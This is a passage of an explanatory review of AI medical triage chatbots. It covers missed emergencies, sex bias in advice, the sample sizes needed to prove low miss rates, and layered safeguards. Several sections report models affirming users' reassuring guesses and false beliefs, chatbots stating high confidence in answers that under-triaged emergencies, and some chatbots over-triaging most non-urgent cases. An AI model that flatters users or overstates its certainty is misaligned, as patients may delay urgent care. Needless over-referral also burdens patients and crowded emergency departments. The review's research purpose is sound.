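Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, so the results describe old models. The participants were also acting, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The old models already had enough medical knowledge for these scenarios, so adding more would do little by itself to improve a newer model's results. The newer model would also have to ask better questions and make clear which possibility the user should act on.

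### "Is this just anxiety?"

Patients often suggest an explanation. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reproduces a case in which a patient with ischaemic heart disease (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) reports occasional chest tightness, poor sleep and restless legs. The patient mentions the strain of looking after elderly parents and asks whether "this is really anxiety". The model replies that the symptoms are "very consistent with anxiety". It then acknowledges the heart disease, lists warning signs such as severe chest pain and fainting, and advises emergency care if any occur.

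Clinicians who reviewed the case judged that the model had put anxiety first and delayed urgent safety instructions, even though the patient had heart disease and new chest tightness. That may be slightly harsh, because the patient wrote of tightness "sometimes" and did not call it new. But the tightness could have been stable angina or an acute coronary syndrome, and the model favoured anxiety without first finding out whether the tightness was new.

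In this case, from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had one language model play the patient and another the doctor, then extracted the doctor's mistakes. Their collection of mistakes shows that an error can happen but not how often it does.

A patient's own explanation is usually weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient with chest tightness has a 10% chance of a heart problem before mentioning anxiety, and that 60% of people with tightness from anxiety suspect anxiety, compared with 30% of people with tightness from a heart problem. The patient's suspicion then halves the odds of a heart problem from 1 in 9 to 1 in 18, which is a probability of about 5%. If the threshold for testing is 2%, the patient still needs tests, and the advice should not change.

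Language models can give too much weight to a user's guesses or reassuring remarks. Some participants in the Bean trial asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully reply. Sivanathan and colleagues cite two further studies. In the first, by Omar and colleagues, models accepted invented clinical details and reasoned from them in 50% to 82% of cases. These figures are not miss rates for triage, because an invented laboratory result is harder to spot than a patient's doubtful guess. In the second, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, training models to be warmer made them more likely to affirm a user's false belief, especially when the user was upset. Models also differ in how they respond to a reassuring remark, as ChatGPT Health and Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

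### Patients who do not fit the textbook

Heart attacks without chest pain are more common in women, older people and people with diabetes, which can damage the nerves that carry pain. A program that relies on the typical description will tend to miss these heart attacks.

A 78-year-old woman with diabetes is suddenly short of breath, and her chance of a heart attack is 5%. She tells the triage program that she has no chest pain. Among breathless people who are not having a heart attack, 90% have no chest pain. The program uses a figure of 5% for painless heart attacks, so it multiplies her odds by 0.05 / 0.90 and arrives at a probability of 0.3%. If 40% of heart attacks in patients like her are painless, the correct multiplier is 0.40 / 0.90, and her probability is 2.3%. With a 2% threshold for sending patients to hospital, the program would wrongly advise her to stay at home, though it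 could be accurate for middle-aged men.

Tests of triage software rarely give separate miss rates for older people or people with diabetes, so the size of this effect is unknown. There is more evidence about sex. Qi Han Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same account of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, symptoms that suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Only the patient's stated age and sex changed. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency department in 30 attempts per patient.

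| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Qi Han Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull with no tumour or other visible cause. The condition mostly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors often manage it in outpatient clinics, so a model that reaches this diagnosis may recommend an appointment. But the condition can permanently damage sight, and a tumour or a clot in the brain's veins can cause the same symptoms.

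This explanation fits some of the results better than others. Claude mentioned the condition for every 25-year-old of either sex, but for the men it nearly always listed a possible tumour or other mass as well. But Gemini mentioned a mass in 26 of its 30 answers about the 25-year-old woman and never sent her to the emergency department. Claude gave most 38-year-old women the same diagnosis as the younger ones and sent them all to the emergency department, so the diagnosis alone does not determine the advice.

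The study shows that a patient's stated sex can change the advice, but not which advice was right, because no clinicians judged the case. Many answers that recommended an appointment also called for "urgent evaluation", which the three-option scale could not record.

Auger and Scott also found that GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice to 23.5% of simulated women with headache emergencies and 7.3% of simulated men. The men and women were different patients with different missing facts, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with sex. In the ChatGPT Health study, varying the race and sex of the same patients had no significant effect. The evidence suggests that some models under-triage some women with headaches, but it does not establish a general rule. It also does not cover heart attacks, although Qi Han Wong cites research showing that women with acute coronary syndrome wait longer for treatment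 from doctors.

Models can be more cautious with older patients. GPT-5.2 recommended a CT scan for 88.1% of headache patients over 70 and 38.3% of those under 30. This probably reflects standard advice that a new headache in later life needs investigation, so it is weak evidence that a model would recognize a heart attack in an 80-year-old whose only symptom is exhaustion.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

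Zhu and colleagues found that most models were no less confident when they made severe errors, so a nurse could not have used low confidence to spot those errors. An error was severe if the model chose one of the two least urgent levels for a patient whom hospital staff had placed in one of the two most urgent. Each model scored all five urgency levels, and the researchers treated the highest score as its confidence.

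One reason may be that this kind of confidence doesn't measure the danger to the patient. Suppose a model assigns a patient a 60% chance of belonging at level 4, 25% at level 2 and 15% at level 1, the most urgent. Its confidence is 60%, although it estimates a 40% chance that the patient is in serious danger. For a second patient, it assigns 50% each to levels 4 and 5. Its confidence is only 50%, but it estimates no chance of serious danger. An alarm set to go off below 55% would alert the nurse to the second patient but not the first.

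A better alarm would add up the probabilities of the dangerous levels. Sivanathan and colleagues similarly argue that the useful question about diagnoses is how confidently the model has excluded the dangerous ones. The alarm would still need accurate estimates. It would not go off if the model gave a haemorrhage a probability of zero because nobody mentioned a sudden onset.

Having a model check its own answer may not solve the problem either. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often models' judgments of their own answers agreed with those answers. The more self-consistent models were also more likely to repeat clinician-confirmed medical mistakes. The study covered only about ten models, so some other difference between them could explain this, and the link disappeared when the researchers compared medical topics within the same model. Still, the result is a reason to treat a model's agreement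 with its own answer as weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Does training make models overlook danger?

Sivanathan and colleagues attribute these failures to training, which in their view never teaches a model that a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. Learning to predict text trains a model to build on the facts it is given, which don't include a symptom that nobody has mentioned. Tuning for helpfulness can favour agreeing with the user and giving a complete answer over asking another question. The model may therefore have the knowledge to ask about a sudden onset without having been trained to ask.

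Eight of the paper's 13 authors list the company Atman Labs as an affiliation, and the paper declares no conflict of interest. Its main figures match their sources, but some support less than the paper implies. The rise from 5.2% to 13.8% applies only to GPT-5.2's decisions about tests. The paper attributes the drop in the Bean trial mainly to the models, which failed to ask for missing details or to make sure the final answer included the right condition. Participants also left out facts and discarded correct suggestions, and the trial cannot show how often better questions would have prevented these errors.

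The argument explains why a model might be unsafe by default, but not that it must be. Models that went through both stages of training differ greatly in caution, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini did in tests by Linzmayer and colleagues. Each of the three models in Qi Han Wong's study sent at least 90% of the 65-year-olds to the emergency department, so they can act on a possible danger when something in the message prompts them to.

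Developers can also change what training rewards. For example, Fansi Tchango and colleagues greatly improved how their small diagnostic programs handled severe diseases by training them on whole lists of possible diseases. Developers of large language models could give higher rewards to answers that ask about red flags, or larger penalties for missed emergencies. Companies do not publish full details of their training, so outsiders cannot tell how much they already do this.

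Instructions can help without any new training. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. The basic version let the user lead the conversation. Two others followed the outline of a doctor's interview and asked when the symptoms began, what made them worse and which risk factors the user had. The remaining two chose their own questions but had to keep asking for a minimum number of turns.

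The four interviewing versions had, on average, 27.6% higher top-five accuracy than the basic one. Accuracy was 77.5% with the doctor's outline and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A question about risk factors might have led the woman with chest pain in the earlier example to mention the knee operation she thought irrelevant.

Asking more questions does not always help. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Li and colleagues in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3%. The SymptomAI result is more relevant to everyday use because its users had real symptoms, but it is weak evidence about emergencies. Its accuracy figures come from at most the 1,228 users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, and a system can score well on top-five accuracy while still missing dangerous conditions.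 People with the most severe symptoms probably called an ambulance instead of joining a Fitbit study, and anyone who died after using the chatbot could not have reported a diagnosis.

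## What evidence would show that a system rarely misses?

A developer who claims that a program rarely misses pulmonary embolism needs to have tested it on several hundred people who had the condition. Those people should resemble the program's users, and someone has to find out what happened to the ones the program would have kept at home. No study discussed so far does all of this for pulmonary embolism.

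### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a program misses a share p of the people who have a disease, and a test includes n such people. If the cases are independent, the chance that the program catches every one is (1 − p)^n. A program with a 3% miss rate would get a perfect score on 100 cases about 5% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would be that unlikely:

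(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation for a side effect not seen in a trial.

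To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 people with the disease and no misses. If 1 user in 100 has the disease, that means testing about 30,000 users. A program can also pass with some misses, but the test has to be larger:

| Misses | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Miss rate in the test | Users needed if 1 in 100 has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 29,900 |
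| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 47,300 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 62,800 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | 104,900 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% | 169,300 |

Good programs are most likely to fail the smallest test. A program with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 cases. With 1,693 cases and ten misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 77%. The developer should choose the size of the test in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the test too easy to pass.

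The miss rate a program has to beat matters as much as the size of the test. Clinicians miss an estimated 1.5% of heart attacks, so a program would have to catch 199 in a row to show that it does better. They miss an estimated 20.4% of clots in the veins and lungs, so 14 in a row would be enough for clots. A developer could truthfully claim to beat clinicians on clots after testing only those 14 cases, even though the program's real miss rate might still be 15%.

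A perfect score on a mixed set of emergencies is weak evidence about each disease in it. In the Nigerian fever benchmark by Gabriel and colleagues, no model kept any of the 100 emergencies at the health centre, and the published interval allows a miss rate of up to 3.6%. (This is slightly more than 3 / n because the interval is two-sided.) Only ten of the 100 were cases of cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, so a perfect score on those cases is compatible with a miss rate of 26% for that disease.

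### Thirty versions of one patient

All of these numbers assume independent cases. Testers often write a few patients' stories and vary the age, sex or wording to get hundreds of responses. If a program misjudges one version of a story, it will probably misjudge the others too, so each extra version adds less information than a new patient would. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases the responses are worth:

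effective cases = responses / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each story. The correlation ρ is 0 if the result on one version gives no hint about the next, and 1 if every version of a story gets the same result. Suppose a program makes no errors on ten stories with 30 versions each:

| Correlation ρ | Effective cases | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
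| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Responses to variants of the same story can be very strongly correlated. The ChatGPT Health study collected 192 responses to six emergency stories, and nearly all the errors were on one story. The correlation was about 0.75, so the 192 responses provide roughly as much information as eight independent cases. Variants are still useful for other purposes, such as testing whether a patient's sex or a friend's reassurance changes the advice.

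Test cases must be representative as well as independent, because the interval allows only for chance. A perfect score on 299 textbook embolisms, with sudden breathlessness and a swollen leg, doesn't show that the system would catch an embolism in an older patient whose only symptom is tiredness. The TriageMaster study, with 5,210 cases of acute coronary syndrome, was large enough to place the model's miss rate between about 4% and 5%, but only for patients whose histories a doctor had already taken.

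### Patients who never enter the study

Researchers who test a system on real patients usually have to exclude the most dangerous cases. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE interviewed 100 people by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such conversations might still need stopping.

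Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the lack of safety stops is not evidence about how the system handles emergencies. The study also excluded people with mental health complaints, people with more than one complaint, people who had only a phone, and people known to be pregnant, which removes most ectopic pregnancies. Patients over 60 made over half of the clinic's 1,452 urgent-care visits in that period, whereas 51% of the participants were under 50.

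The watching doctors spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms of a possible emergency, which the patient did not have, and another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. That kind of mistake could matter a great deal in a patient with a possible clot.

AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. But no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98. The clinic's doctors also received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, although some had no time to read it, so their diagnoses were not fully independent of the system's.

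A confidence cut-off can also remove difficult cases. In a telemedicine study by Saenz and colleagues, which Sivanathan and colleagues discuss, agreement with clinicians was 96.3% in the 1,094 encounters above a preset confidence threshold and 87.0% in those below it. Overall agreement would have been 94.4% if the threshold had excluded a fifth of all encounters, and 91.7% if it had excluded half.

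The cut-off worked reasonably well as a filter. It removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the right one, so about 18% of these errors passed with high confidence. Using a cut-off is sensible if a clinician takes over every case below it, but the developer then has to report how many cases that is and how quickly the clinician sees them. The study also included only encounters with a single problem and a fairly definite diagnosis, so the most ambiguous patients were missing from both groups. About 40 disagreements remained even above the cut-off, and these could all have been trivial or could have included several missed clots.

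Tests on old records can exclude people too. Sivanathan and colleagues also discuss a study of more than 500 emergency-department cases. The researchers in that study took patients' histories from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, and dropped cases with incomplete documentation. The models in Auger and Scott's headache study did worst on incomplete histories.

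### Misses that nobody sees

When an app sends someone to hospital, a scan or blood test soon shows whether it was right, but when it tells someone to rest at home, usually nobody checks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, therefore advises that when a study reports zero harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

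Suppose 100 users of an app have a pulmonary embolism. The app sends 80 to hospital, where scans find the clots, and advises 20 to stay at home, so its true miss rate is 20%. Of those 20, eight get worse and reach a hospital, two die at home and have their deaths recorded as heart attacks, and ten recover without ever learning what they had. Hospital records then show 88 embolisms, of which the app missed eight, or 9%. If three of the eight went to a hospital that shares no data with the developer, the apparent miss rate falls to 6% (5 of 85).

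Counts of missed diagnoses leave out many fatal cases because few people who die have an autopsy. *Incidence of acute type A aortic dissection in emergency departments*, a study of Berlin hospitals, estimated from autopsies that doctors detect only about half of dissections (tears) in the part of the aorta nearest the heart. The estimate is rough because it scales up 12 dissections found in autopsies of about 6% of the people who died. Doctors may also be more likely to request an autopsy when a death is unexplained, which would exaggerate the number of undetected cases. But even if doctors missed only about a quarter of these dissections, a program tested against hospital diagnoses would look much safer than it was.

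Even careful follow-up can leave the miss rate unknown. After the 12,853 discharges in *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management*, 897 patients returned to an emergency department within 30 days. Three of them had a pulmonary embolism and one had an aortic dissection. Three embolisms are a tiny share of 12,853 discharges, but the miss rate also depends on how many embolisms doctors found at the first visit. If they had found 27, the miss rate would be 10%, and if they had found 297, it would be 1%.

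### Linking advice to later admissions

A developer can find many hidden misses by matching the system's advice to hospital and death records. Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE) counts how often a specific dangerous disease follows a specific symptom, such as a stroke soon after a visit for dizziness. If the first diagnosis was right, that disease should be no more common in the following weeks than at other times. Counting everyone who comes back does not work well, because many people return for unrelated reasons.

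SPADE can run in either direction. A look-forward analysis starts with everyone who had the symptom and counts later cases of the disease. For an invented app, it might go like this:

- In one year, the app advises 50,000 users with chest pain to stay at home.
- Within 30 days, 64 of them enter hospital with a pulmonary embolism or die of one.
- Later in the year, the same users have about four embolisms every 30 days, which is the background rate.
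- The excess is 64 − 4 = 60 probable misses.
- The app sent another 10,000 users to hospital, and 240 of them had an embolism.
- The estimated miss rate is 60 / (60 + 240) = 20%.

The analyst should also count a disease unrelated to chest pain, such as appendicitis. If appendicitis also rose in the first 30 days, the users may have been in worse health than usual, and the 60 would be too high. The 60 could also be too low, because it leaves out anyone who recovered undiagnosed or died with the wrong cause on the certificate.

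A look-back analysis starts with people who have the disease and checks their earlier visits. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* compared the symptoms stroke patients had reported at earlier emergency visits with the pattern expected by chance, which shows which symptoms doctors most often misread. *Factors Associated With Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* used claims from an American insurer that covers more than 75 million people. Claims record visits to different hospitals, so they can capture patients like the three who went elsewhere.

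Looking back also makes the sample size manageable. A developer could start with embolism patients in hospital and find out which of them had used the app and what it had advised, instead of following 30,000 users to find 299 embolisms. However, this group excludes everyone who never reached a hospital.

*How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* cites an analysis of Californian claims under Medicare, the American programme mainly for people over 65, in which emergency departments missed more than 2% of heart attacks throughout 2006 to 2014. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* notes that SPADE measures errors on average and is hard to interpret for an individual patient. SPADE suits diseases that get worse within days, as most must-not-miss diagnoses do. It also requires the developer to know who the users are, with their consent,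 so it can't be used for anonymous chatbots.

### What each kind of study can detect

| Evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Wrong advice on a known set of facts, even for very rare diseases | Failure to ask for a fact that the case supplies |
| Simulated patients who withhold facts | Failure to ask about red flags | Problems with symptoms or phrasing that the simulator never produces |
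| Silent running beside clinicians | Misses in real patients, including those the software would have sent home | What people would do with the advice |
| Randomised trial | Whether users end up better or worse off | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |
| Monitoring after release | Rare misses, and changes after an update | Misses that leave no trace in any record |

Testers can easily rerun written cases on every new version of a system, and can include 300 aortic dissections without waiting years for them to occur. Simulated patients add a conversation to the test. Sivanathan and colleagues want testers to vary systematically how much the patient leaves out, and to check the simulator before they trust it. Clinicians should be unable to tell its transcripts from real ones, rare dangerous presentations should be as frequent and varied as in life, and scores should predict results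 with real patients. The last check is the most important, because a simulator can sound convincing but never simulate a patient with a painless heart attack.

In silent running, the software assesses real patients as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* places such studies between tests on old data and clinical use. People in a waiting room could answer a triage program's questions on a tablet and then get their usual care. This is probably the best way to measure a miss rate, because clinicians examine the people the program would have sent home, and the study can include emergencies without putting patients at risk. Patients still need to be followed up, since clinicians miss cases too. The study also leaves out people who decide not to seek care and those too ill to type.

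Only a randomised trial can show whether people are better off with the software than without it. Such trials are scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine that found 19 randomised trials with real-world data. Trials must also be large, and therefore expensive, when the disease is rare. If 1% of users had an embolism and a program cut the share missed from 20% to 10%, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if it identified every embolism.

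Monitoring a system after release can cover more people than any trial, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk. Complaints and incident reports are a poor basis for estimating how often the system misses a diagnosis, because nobody knows how many misses go unreported. Guidance for drug regulators advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Automatic searches of health records work better. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes electronic triggers, which scan records for warning signs such as an unexpected return visit so that a clinician can review the case.

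A developer needs more than one of these, partly because software changes faster than evidence accumulates. At 100 users with chest pain a day, finding 299 embolisms would take about ten months, and the chatbot's underlying model may be replaced before then. In the AMIE study of 100 patients, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow, so their results describe a mixture of two systems. A practical plan would measure the miss rate once by silent running, rerun a large fixed set of cases after every update, and repeat the silent study if the scores drop or the model changes substantially. That plan works only if the first silent study shows that scores on the fixed cases track misses in real patients.

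### The minimum report

Anyone who publishes a test of triage software should report at least the following. The example describes an invented program that ran silently in emergency departments. Brackets show two-sided 95% intervals.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version 4.2, March to August 2026, no updates during the test |
| People tested | 40,000 adults with chest pain or breathlessness |
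| Exclusions | 310 people too ill to type, of whom 46 had one of the three conditions below; 2,900 who declined |
| How the outcome was found | Hospital diagnosis, plus admissions and deaths within 30 days for 97% of people |
| Pulmonary embolism missed | 6 of 400, or 1.5% (0.6% to 3.2%) |
| Acute coronary syndrome missed | 40 of 2,000, or 2.0% (1.4% to 2.7%) |
| Aortic dissection missed | 0 of 12, or 0% (0% to 26%) |
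| Over-triage | 9,400 of the 37,588 people with none of the three conditions, or 25% |
| Embolism missed, under 75 | 2 of 320, or 0.6% (0.1% to 2.2%) |
| Embolism missed, 75 and over | 4 of 80, or 5.0% (1.4% to 12%) |

A real report would need similar rows for sex, ethnicity, language and long-term illnesses such as diabetes. Zghebi and Brown found almost no safety data of this kind for AI triage in general practice. Small groups produce wide intervals, and the difference between the two age groups here is based on very few misses. But without separate rows for age, a reader would apply the 1.5% to a patient of 80, for whom the best estimate is more than three times as high.

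The report should describe the exclusions in the same detail. The 46 people who were too ill to type are about 2% of those with one of the three conditions, and a program for home use would need a safe way to handle them, such as telling anyone who struggles to answer to call an ambulance. The report should also include the dissection row, even though 12 cases prove very little, because without it buyers might assume that a program with low miss rates for clots and heart attacks is equally good at finding a torn aorta.

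## How can a system catch dangerous conditions without sending everyone to hospital?

A developer can put several safeguards around the main model, so that one may catch a patient another misses. The safeguards can't all be as cautious as possible, because a system that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital isn't triaging them.

A hypothetical case shows how the safeguards work together. At nine in the morning, a 44-year-old woman tells an app that she has had a sharp pain in the left side of her chest since waking. It hurts more when she breathes in, and she thinks she slept awkwardly.

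### Fixed red-flag questions

The app asks everyone with chest pain the same short list of questions and records "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each. Is the pain crushing, or does it spread to the arm, jaw or back? Has the user fainted, coughed up blood or become breathless? Is one leg swollen? Has the user had an operation in the past four weeks, or ever had a blood clot? The woman answers no to everything except the question about clots. She says she had "something" in her leg in 2015 but isn't sure what it was.

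Developers cannot rely on a language model to ask such questions by itself. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested 11 models on patient messages that revealed the facts in stages. Even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models held back and asked for more information in only 33.5% of cases where that was the right response. An answer that asked a question but also recommended a visit may have counted as a failure, so the figure could somewhat understate how often the models asked questions. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models also fix on the patient's main complaint and give too little weight to what emerges later.

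A fixed list of questions fails if the app chooses the wrong list. A man whose heart attack feels like indigestion may get questions about his stomach. Long interviews may also drive people away. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared two versions of Infermedica's Symptomate, a questionnaire and a chatbot, which estimate disease probabilities in the same way. The chatbot took a median of 8 minutes 21 seconds, and 46% of the people who started it left before the end. The questionnaire took about half as long, and 27% left. Other differences between the versions may explain part of this gap, but the gap is still a good reason to ask about the deadliest conditions first.

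### Rules that override the model

The system then checks the answers against fixed rules. Each rule lists one or more red flags, and if the user reports all of them, the system sends the user to emergency care regardless of the model's output. A rule that combines pain on breathing in with a swollen calf would have sent the woman with the recent knee operation in the earlier example to emergency care. No rule applies to the 44-year-old, because the rule about earlier clots applies only if the user answers "yes".

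Noora Health, a non-profit, has tested such rules on real messages. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from families in India, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of picking out the emergencies for the nurses. The test used 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

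| Who decides | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A language model with a list of danger signs | 83 of 147 (56%) | 44 of 280 (16%) |
| A language model that reads the clinicians' rules | 123 of 147 (84%) | 87 of 280 (31%) |
| Fixed rules, after a model extracts the symptoms | 119 of 147 (81%) | 73 of 280 (26%) |

The fixed rules caught 36 more emergencies than the list of danger signs and raised 29 more false alarms. Most of the gain came from writing the rules down, since the model did about as well when it applied them itself. The advantage of fixed rules is that clinicians can see which one caused an error and change it without retesting the model. They started with 231 rules and have added 48 since June 2026.

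The fixed rules still missed 28 emergencies. Rules fail when nobody foresaw the case or when the model passes on the wrong facts. A pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167, but the relevant rule covered only women already enrolled as high-risk. Another woman asked about swelling in her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that she had trouble breathing, which set off a false alarm. Extraction errors like this may be common. In Infermedica's preliminary internal tests, which Marecka and colleagues mention, roughly a quarter of the symptoms the chatbot recorded were wrong (73% precision).

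### A threshold for each condition

If no rule applies, the app turns to probabilities. Each dangerous disease has its own action threshold. Because several small risks can add up, the app divides each probability p by its threshold t, adds up the results, and sends the user to hospital if:

p₁ / t₁ + p₂ / t₂ + … > 1

This follows from the threshold formula if the user has at most one of the diseases. A threshold of t means a miss is 1/t − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. The expected harm of waiting is therefore the sum of p × (1/t − 1) over the diseases, and the expected harm of a needless referral is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities. Waiting does more harm exactly when the total above is greater than 1.

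The woman's probabilities and thresholds are invented:

| Condition | Probability | Threshold | Probability / threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.9% | 2% | 0.45 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.4% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Aortic dissection | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.3% | 3% | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.95 |

Her total is just below 1, so the app does not send her to hospital.

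Thresholds don't help if the probabilities are wrong, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a probability. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

### Stating what the app has not excluded

The app must also list the dangerous conditions that remain possible and explain why each one does. For this woman, the list would include pulmonary embolism, because her earlier leg problem is unclear and her blood oxygen is unknown, and acute coronary syndrome, because she has had no ECG or troponin test. Requiring the list makes it harder for a model to rule out an embolism without explanation once it has identified a strained muscle as the likely cause, and a nurse can use the list to decide where to start.

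An app can exclude very little without tests, so almost everyone with chest pain would get the same list of conditions that had not been ruled out, and would soon learn to skip it. A more sensible design would show the full list to the nurse and give the user only the parts that affect what to do next. No study discussed so far has tested such a list, so its benefit is uncertain.

### Human review when facts are missing

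An unanswered question should trigger human review if the answer could change the advice. The app checks this by recalculating with the most worrying plausible answer. If the woman's leg problem was a clot, her odds of an embolism might triple, which would raise her probability to about 2.7% and her total to about 1.8, well over the limit. The app asks again. She still isn't sure, so it passes her to a nurse, who must call her within 30 minutes.

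The nurse asks whether she took blood thinners in 2015. She didn't, and she now remembers that a doctor diagnosed a torn calf muscle. Her total stays below 1, and the nurse agrees that she can stay at home.

Human review fails if no nurse is free, or if nurses check the wrong patients. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of hospital outpatient clinics, recommends that a senior nurse confirm every decision at the two most urgent levels. That would remove some false alarms, but it would not have caught the one critical patient the system missed, whom it had rated as medium urgency. Nurses would catch more misses if they reviewed patients just below the threshold, like the woman with a total of 0.95. The paper also recommends reassessing anyone who has waited too long for their condition, which could catch some of the rest.

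### Safety-netting

Before the woman closes the app, it tells her to call an ambulance if she becomes breathless, faints or coughs up blood, to go to an emergency department if her leg swells, and to see a doctor if the pain is no better by noon the next day. At eight that evening she is out of breath on the stairs. She calls an ambulance, and a scan finds a clot in her lung. Every earlier safeguard had failed to flag her, and she reached hospital because of the warning, about 11 hours after first opening the app.

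Safety-netting works only if the user can find the warning and remember it. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT told them to lie down, listed a dozen accompanying symptoms that would warrant an ambulance, went through the common harmless causes, and only then asked about their own symptoms. Putting the emergency warning before the questions is defensible, because someone having a stroke should not have to answer questions first, but a dizzy person may not get through such a long list.

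A system also needs to act on a patient's present symptoms, even if it warns about future ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig argue that the chatbot that suggested anxiety to a patient with heart disease failed to do this.

### The price of caution

A developer can make any of these safeguards stricter, but each further gain in sensitivity produces more false alarms than the last. The table shows this for a program like System B in the earlier example, where 300 of 10,000 people with chest pain have a dangerous condition. Each row is a point on the program's sensitivity and specificity curve. The calculation assumes that risk scores follow two bell curves of the same width, one for people with a dangerous condition and one for everyone else.

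| Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 240 | 485 | – |
| 90% | 89% | 270 | 1,107 | 21 |
| 95% | 80% | 285 | 1,940 | 56 |
| 98% | 67% | 294 | 3,226 | 143 |
| 99% | 56% | 297 | 4,233 | 336 |
| 100% | 0% | 300 | 9,700 | 1,822 |

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% is worth the extra false alarms, but raising it from 90% to 95% is not quite worth them. Lowering a program's alarm threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, whereas better questions or rules can improve the trade-off at every threshold. Noora Health's rules seem to have done this, since they raised sensitivity by 24 percentage points and lowered specificity by only 10.

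Some chatbots are already very cautious. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test missed few emergencies, but they rated about 61% of the less urgent cases as more urgent than they were.

If a needless hospital visit costs a patient $200 in fees and lost wages, the extra false alarms from raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% in the table cost patients about $167,000, or $11,000 for each extra case caught. False alarms also crowd emergency departments, and Hua and colleagues cite reviews that link crowding to delayed care and worse outcomes. However, *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* notes that systematic reviews have found no evidence that cautious symptom checkers make patients less safe. This is only partly reassuring, because much of the harm from crowding would fall on other people in the queue, and a study that followed only the app's users would not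 detect it.

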